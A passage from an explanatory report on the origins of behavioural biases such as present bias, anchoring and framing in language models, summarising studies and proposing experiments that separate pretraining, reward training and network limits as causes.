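| Human text | The bias is present after the first stage of training, before any reward | Compare versions of the model saved at each stage |
| Training reward | The bias appears or grows when reward training begins | Train copies of one model with different rewards |
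| The network's limits | The bias remains when the problem involves no waiting | Replace each delay with a sum that shrinks in steps |

Language models can learn descriptions of human biases from their training text, as well as the biases themselves. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model preferred 17 cents in one week to 20 cents in four, but switched to the 20 when the earlier sum fell to 16. When the researchers asked why, it explained its answers with the theory of hyperbolic discounting, so its training text evidently included descriptions of the bias they were looking for.

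*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested seven models on six biases other than present bias. The models clearly showed only one of these in the same direction as people: anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate. Four others tended to run the opposite way in every model, though with five questions per bias this was statistically reliable only for framing. Models may have learned from texts that warn against these biases and then overcorrected, much as Qwen3-8B did when it played a heroin user practising restraint. Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the biases, which counts against the idea that they come from too little computation. But the experiment only partly controlled how long the models reasoned, and Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, never averaged more than about 620 tokens.

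Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found that larger and newer models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences. Claude 2 matched the typical human answer on one of six questions and Claude 3 Opus on four. If limited capacity caused these human-like biases, they should have been weaker in the larger models. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings is partly responsible. But a larger network is also better at predicting what people write, so copying human writing would explain the result equally well. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and training has changed since.

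*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) describes cross-tuning, which could separate these explanations. The researchers took models with different patterns of bias and trained them on each other's instruction data. They also measured how much the biases varied through chance differences in training. They concluded that the biases they studied originated in pretraining and that finetuning modified them. For discounting, the same experiment would swap the instruction data of a patient model and an impatient one. If each kept its own level of patience, the cause would lie in pretraining.

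That design covers examples of good answers, but rewards need a separate test. Buchanan and Foster came close to running one. They adjusted an open model's parameters to give it a chosen attitude to risk, and its later choices closely matched the target. Later training can evidently instill a preference, and could probably instill a discount rate too, but this doesn't show that the rewards developers use today do so.

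The network's limits are the easiest cause to check, because a prompt can use Enke and colleagues' shrinking sums unchanged. If a model values these sums as it values delayed ones, its discount curve probably reflects how it does arithmetic. Running the test with and without written reasoning would show whether more computation straightens the curve.

To test for present bias itself, an experimenter would have to ask a model well in advance to choose between a smaller reward and a larger, later one, let it work on a long task, and then offer it the smaller reward immediately. The experimenter could also let the model rule out the smaller reward beforehand, as Rachlin and Green did with their pigeons. The rewards should help with the task, as extra computing time would, because the model can't spend money offered in a prompt.
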